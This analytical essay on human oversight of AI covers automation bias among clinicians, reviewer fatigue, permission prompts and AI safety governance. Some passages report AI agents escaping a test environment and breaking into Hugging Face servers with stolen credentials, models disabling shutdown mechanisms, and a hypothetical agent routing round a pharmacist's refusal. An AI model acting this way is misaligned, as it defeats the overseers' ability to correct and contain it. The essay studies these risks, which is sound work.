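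The companies' safety policies leave them room to change course. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with dangerous capabilities and, for the most dangerous level, during development too. But it also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It replaced that promise with weaker commitments in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may let less careful developers take the lead.

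That argument has some force, but it also lets the people who would have to order the pause decide that the conditions for one aren't met. Anthropic's statement to Axios that it "may" hold back leaves the choice to the same people.

### What the EU can order

Governments do not depend on a company's promises in the same way. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules but not these powers.

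The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 it can request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These are real powers over what companies sell in Europe. They are less well suited to the models that worry Axios's sources, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling all apply to models that a company has put on the market or is about to. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If a company trains a model and uses it only in its own laboratories, the Commission's power to stop it is at best debatable. This is a serious gap if Anthropic is right that keeping a model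 internal doesn't make it safe.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A board or regulator can act only on the reasons it has heard for stopping a model, and many of those reasons come from employees. To supply them, employees need the freedom to raise concerns more than they need a veto.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

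The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

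The public record doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and a safety researcher can break those rules like anyone else. Whoever is right, the researchers also say in the letter that they fear OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have chilled a culture that used to encourage open disagreement about safety. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious response is to have fewer of them.

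A California law passed in 2025 bars large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It is less clear whether the law protects staff who talk to an outside evaluator.

### The agent has to stop too

When a counsellor changed a profile set by the Polish profiling tool, the tool could not undo the change. An AI agent, however, keeps working after a person says no, unless it obeys or someone shuts it off. Suppose the pharmacist rejects the new opioid limit, but the agent still has the task of updating the drug library. It might split the change into smaller ones or send the same proposal to a colleague on the night shift. The limit may then go up even though the pharmacist has the right to refuse, a working button and a supportive manager.

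In experiments so far, most models have stopped when told to, but some have disabled or worked around the shutdown mechanism, occasionally after being explicitly told to allow shutdown. Mills's sources say the newest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in the companies' own tests.

The hospital can stop the agent without its cooperation by revoking the agent's password to the drug library or shutting down the server it runs on. But someone has to set this up in advance and know every account to disable and every copy of the agent to shut down. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, and the company could not have cancelled those by revoking the ones it had issued.

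## Can skilled people tell when an AI system is wrong?

The power to overrule a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when the system is wrong. Medicine is a good field for testing whether skilled people can tell. Doctors have years of training, researchers often know the correct diagnosis, and in an experiment nobody punishes a doctor for disagreeing with the computer. If she still accepts a wrong answer, she probably lacks the competence to recognize the error.

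### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

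| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told its novices from its experts. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

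*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the clinical evidence, warns against applying these percentages to real hospitals. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists might take more care with a real patient, but they might also be less alert to an AI that makes a mistake only once in 200 scans.

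A bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own. Part of the gap in the table may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

Two smaller studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had flagged something harmless on half of the scans.

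Inexperienced readers rated these harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. With only three readers at each level, this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected, but the harm to the inexperienced readers is hard to dismiss. The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every real aneurysm with it and only 69% without it.

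Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding they doubted because of the possible legal consequences. Outside the experiment, some doctors may therefore act on an AI's finding even when they recognize that it is wrong.

The other study, which Sánchez describes, tested what happens when the AI misses something. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included an unusual number of errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead readers too.

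### Does training in AI help?

Teaching doctors how AI goes wrong is the obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested doctors who had received such teaching. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

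About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the score is an average over all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points.

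The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. It also compared flawed advice with error-free advice rather than with no advice, which leaves open whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

These errors may not be specific to automation, because wrong information from any source might have had a similar effect. As some evidence for this, Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

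This is a good objection to treating the problem as excessive trust in machines specifically, and it affects the choice of remedy. A course that teaches doctors to distrust computers may do little if they would have believed a colleague just as readily. But an overseer's job is to reject faulty recommendations, and these doctors often failed to, whatever the reason.

### Physicians who held steady

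*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, reports more encouraging results from tests of both laypeople and doctors.

In one study, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Among participants who also saw an explanation written by a large language model, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points in that group and by 14.6 points among participants who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. The explanations seldom described features that weren't there, but they could present real irregularities in a harmless mole as signs of cancer, which a layperson has no way to check.

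The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, but a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

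That may be right, but the physicians' scores also could not have dropped much, because without the AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who would have got a case wrong anyway can follow bad advice without lowering her score.

Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving the same task to 320 medical students, more of whom were "deferential". But they counted anyone who got cases right only when the AI was right as deferential. That would include someone who ignored the AI but didn't know the answers to the two or three cases it got wrong. The students' result may therefore reflect ignorance as well as trust.

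Whether participants answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion also seemed to matter. The researchers assigned the order at random. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the suggestion first. The two groups had similar knowledge on average, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for the difference. However, the study split 153 physicians among eight versions of the task, about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four doctors. Asking doctors to commit to an answer first is easy and probably sensible, but this is weak evidence for requiring it.

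### What could reconcile the studies?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Dratsch and Qazi compared wrong advice with right advice, while Xu compared wrong advice with the physicians' own unaided answers. Across all cases, the AI raised the accuracy of Xu's physicians by about 21 points, and nearly all of that gain came from cases where the AI was right. If Xu had compared right advice with wrong advice, the study would probably have reported a gap of more than 20 points too, and its physicians would have looked much less resilient.

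Experience explains some of the rest. The most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best in both radiology experiments, and Kim's experts did so even though the researchers had told them to look at the AI's findings first. But I doubt expertise explains the steadiness of Xu's physicians, who got nearly nine in ten of the first diagnoses wrong without help. I would put more weight on the fact that their accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

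*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish them, which suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison provides little evidence about their competence, because it did not single out the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

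A better experiment would give doctors no advice, right advice or wrong advice on the same cases, and use cases that doctors usually get right on their own. The AI's errors would also have to be rare enough to resemble real use, so the researchers would need many more doctors or cases.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

Overseeing a machine is harder when it does the task better than the overseer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. That person must judge work she could not have done as well herself, and she gets less practice because the machine now does the task every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely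 needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

Diagnosis may be approaching this point. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they might consult in a hospital, and the study did not measure outcomes for real patients.

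The figures don't include doctors working with MAI-DxO, but we can estimate how accurate their overrides would have to be. Suppose a doctor reviews the AI's answers to 100 of the hard cases, of which 83 are right and 17 wrong. If she replaced every answer with her own, about 36 would be right. If she could tell which 17 were wrong and solved those at her usual rate of 36%, she would correct about six and raise the total to about 89. But if she also replaced seven correct answers with wrong ones, the total would be about 82, slightly lower than without her review.

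More generally, let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Her review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*, or equivalently *r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When an AI is right 83% of the time, an overseer must correct its errors at almost five times the rate at which she spoils its correct answers to avoid lowering overall accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical system called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They would need a ratio of nine to one, or 99 to one if DocBot were 99% accurate. Overseers therefore have to get better at recognizing the AI's errors as it improves, even if their own medical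 knowledge stays the same.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats every error as equally bad and every override as a replacement diagnosis. A doctor can also order another test or withhold a drug from a patient who is allergic to it. The pharmacist can reject the opioid limit without knowing the ideal one. Preventing one death may justify a few unnecessary delays, even if they lower the share of correct decisions.

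Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. An earlier *Science* study, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which the model correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained a patient's illness. A doctor who had never thought of lupus could still check the records for it.

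### Do doctors and AI do better together?

Access to a more accurate AI system doesn't necessarily improve doctors' diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with randomly assigned access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

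The physicians may have gained so little because they asked GPT-4 poor questions, or because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Goh and colleagues did not test either explanation. If the second is right, their physicians trusted the AI too little, whereas Qazi's trusted it too much. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would then help Qazi's physicians but hurt Goh's, because both groups lacked a way to tell good advice from bad.

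Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. It also mentions other work suggesting larger gains when doctors get AI training or the software fits into a collaborative workflow. Part of the gap may therefore come from bad software design and inexperience, which people can fix.

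In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Drawing on this and on research from 2025, In-Mind concludes that involving a human may slightly improve on what people do alone, but tends to reduce accuracy when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

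Outperforming the better of the human and the AI is a demanding standard, and a hospital may care more about improving on its current practice. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two human readings, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added, but the combination clearly improved on the standard method.

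Sánchez suggests that the teams may have done well here and poorly in Goh's trial because of the form of the AI's output. Screening software marks a spot on an image, which a radiologist can then look at. A chatbot gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking it may take almost as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the lupus case, in which the model's answer showed the doctor where to look.

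Before removing a reviewer because she lowers a system's average accuracy, a hospital would need to know that the system really is good. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had worked with it without recognising how poor it was, because they saw alerts one at a time, which usually gives too little information to estimate an error rate.

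### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge worried that skills fade without practice, so an overseer who is competent when a hospital installs an AI may be much less competent two years later.

The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

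That is a large drop in a short time, perhaps suspiciously so for doctors with years of practice. The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have changed once the AI was available. The season or some other trend could also have contributed. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They might have searched less hard because they were used to waiting for a highlight, a habit that could disappear after a few weeks without the software.

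Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly examined how clinicians perform without AI after using it routinely. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but far from established, and we know even less about how long it lasts.

The colonoscopy study also measured how well doctors work without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they catch its mistakes. The two skills probably overlap, because a doctor has to find for herself any adenoma that the software misses. If she became worse at searching, she would catch fewer of these errors. But she could still be good at recognising that a fold of bowel the software has highlighted is harmless.

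Relying on AI may harm beginners more than experts. In the radiology experiments, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled. They would normally improve by reading thousands of scans, but if AI does much of that reading, fewer may become skilled enough to ignore false alarms, as Kim's experts did. No study here has followed trainees long enough to find out.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. This would also let a hospital measure whether its doctors' unaided performance is slipping. But each unassisted colonoscopy session would probably leave some growths undiscovered. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and in 40.4% without it. Radiologists can practise without putting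 patients at risk by using old scans with known answers. That is harder in colonoscopy, where much of the skill lies in steering the camera.

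## How much time does an overseer need, and who provides it?

A doctor who maintains her skills still needs time to use them, and overseers like her seldom control how much time they have. Her employer largely decides how much attention she can give each case by choosing how many reviewers to hire and how much work to send them. The reaction window, the period in which a correction is still possible, depends more on how engineers built the system.

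### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts who work with AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

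An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. This figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 include many cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. But the AI also corrected 29 wrong answers and brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

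The countdown did not make these reversals more common. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points in the cases with a countdown and 19.4 points in those without, but the errors varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates, right or wrong, when they had less time.

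Ten seconds may not be very short for a task that pathologists normally do at a glance. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, which a countdown on each image doesn't reproduce.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies with conflicting results. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation when short of time, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Both results are plausible, since someone in a hurry may accept advice to save effort, or ignore it to avoid spending time reading and checking it. None of these experiments gives a minimum review time that an employer could apply to other work.

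### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, employs doctors to review claims. They have medical training and the power to approve or deny payment. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that some of these doctors spent almost no time on each claim.

The report concerned PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system whose software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination is not on Cigna's list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who signs off on the denial. According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

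Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 15,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 40 full-time doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. If the reported figures are right, the doctors could not have reviewed each patient's case properly, however conscientious they were.

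Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said that it used the software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after patients had received them, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

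Cigna has a reasonable point that comparing two codes doesn't take long. But if the review involves nothing else, the doctor adds little to the software, and nobody has asked whether the patient needed the test. Nick van Terheyden's doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test for his bone pain. Cigna refused to pay, although the test confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The appeal doctor presumably spent more than a second on the case and still got it wrong, so more time alone might not have corrected the first decision.

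*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a case in which extra time apparently did help. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled a request for an epilepsy evaluation of a newborn. A nurse had entered the mother as the patient, a mistake that would almost certainly have led to a denial, and Day corrected it. Day said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and told her to work faster or risk losing her job. She also said Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases and penalised her for using too many.

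Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits in March 2025 but let part of the suit proceed. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) states that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut, but no trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure.

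### Do reviewers relax with AI-written code?

The Cigna doctors allegedly had too little time from the start. Even reviewers who begin carefully may give each case less attention as they review more of them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this decline among people who check code written by AI agents, in *Habituation at the Gate*. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent proposes a change in a "pull request". A human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or comment on particular lines.

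The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. From the first tenth to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

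Better code could explain part of this. The companies behind the main agents in the study updated them during 2025, and if the code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that the fall in comments points towards habituation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents for good reason would still inspect the code as closely. But reviewers often comment when they find a problem, so better code would produce fewer comments even if reviewers read it as carefully as before.

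Some of the other evidence favours habituation. The typical request did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not just easier. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the first half of 2025, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise in approvals also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, whereas better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. But experience and calendar time are hard to separate, since everyone gains experience as the months pass. Counting the bugs that later turned up in approved code would be a better test.

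The median time between an agent's request and the person's review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second half. This measure includes the time a request waits before the reviewer opens it, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers took more care. A request could wait all day and then get a one-minute glance. A growing backlog could therefore make reviews both later and less careful.

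### Permission prompts

Coding agents also ask for much quicker decisions. Before running a command or changing a file, an agent may prompt the user and wait for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. They are choosier about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents.

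Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people miss dangerous ones. To find out whether they do, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

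The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 17% is a poor result for testers who had seen few prompts. Most of them missed the command before they had much chance to get tired, so more breaks would probably not have been enough.

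Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue. For example, an agent might stop asking about a type of command after someone has approved it 20 times, even if that person approved 15 of the prompts without reading them.

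Asking users less often does not necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about each action, although users still explicitly approved most of the overreach.

More time for each prompt would not always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking command to build a program that relies on a malicious package. A script in the package secretly reads the user's login key. The prompt shows only the command, so the user, like the pharmacist with the misleading summary, could study it for an hour without finding anything wrong.

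### How many people does the work need?

Suppose a hospital's AI agents produce 200 flagged actions a day, and a person needs three minutes to check each one. That comes to ten hours of attention, more than one reviewer can provide in an eight-hour shift. If a reviewer can manage six hours of careful work a day, the hospital needs two. If each check took 8.9 minutes, as the pharmacists' reviews in intensive care did, the hospital would need almost 30 hours of attention a day and five reviewers.

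Two reviewers may still be too few when many cases arrive together. Between them they can check 40 actions an hour, which is plenty if the 200 are spread over the working day. But suppose a faulty update makes the agents produce 60 at once, and each action takes effect after half an hour. The reviewers will check 20 of them in time, and the other 40 will take effect unchecked.

A hospital with only one reviewer can hire another, flag fewer actions, or make the agents wait for review. The first costs money, the second may let dangerous actions through, and the third gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive. If the hospital does none of these, the reviewer's six hours allow 108 seconds per action instead of three minutes. No manager has to approve that cut, and it happens again whenever the hospital adds agents without adding reviewers.

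### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

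At about 44 miles per hour, the car travelled roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so nobody could have responded usefully to the warning. But the operator's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

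An operator watching the road therefore had several seconds to react, while one relying on the alarm had almost no time. Uber's engineers had created that second situation when they decided how the software would handle an emergency. The company had also cut its test car crews from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to an automated car.

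With software agents, the time to intervene can run out before anyone notices a problem. Zhong and colleagues analysed public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable. Noticing a deletion at once does not help someone who has no backup. The true share of unrecoverable cases may be lower, because people are probably more likely to post about a lost hard drive than a file they restored in a minute.

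Engineers can sometimes give an overseer more time to step in. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them. The agent can keep working, and the user can still reject the changes an hour later. She still needs enough attention to review them, and the method can't take back a password the agent has already leaked.

### A thousand targets in a day

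Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average. The rate alone does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, although it sounds much like the Cigna case.

If a single team had approved all 1,000 targets in turn that day, it would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Working in parallel, 100 teams could have spent almost two and a half hours on each. Officers might also have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the reported figure alone, because it doesn't include how many people reviewed the targets, when they did so or what information they had.

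One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

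Amodei's statement doesn't show how much time the reviewers had, since a human decision can take two seconds or two days. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a longer look at the same file might not have prevented the strike. A reviewer would have needed a reason to suspect that the file was old and time to get newer information.

### Who has time to check AI research?

AI companies face a similar staffing problem in their own laboratories, where agents now do a growing share of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of this work as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. Having the capacity for oversight doesn't guarantee that it happens, because a company with enough experts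 and good tools may still skip the checking to save money or time.

Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents can produce more code, experiments and decisions than people did, all of which may need review. The company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents leave extensive records, may eventually make fewer mistakes than people, and can take over routine work, leaving researchers more time to check. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might instead use that time to make models more capable, which could increase the need for oversight.

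Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). This figure measures how often people were involved, not how closely they looked. Someone who typed a one-line instruction and someone who checked every line might both count as steering. The other 12% of changes may also have had a human reviewer at the end.

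In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

A higher success rate does not necessarily mean less checking. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten of these tasks and about five succeed. Some failures will be obvious, such as when the code crashes. But if she can't tell the other results apart at a glance and spends 45 minutes checking each of the ten, she needs seven and a half hours, which is most of her working day. If next year's agents complete nine out of ten, she may still have to check all ten to find the one failure. She may also have 50 results to check by then, because more reliable agents are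 worth giving more work.

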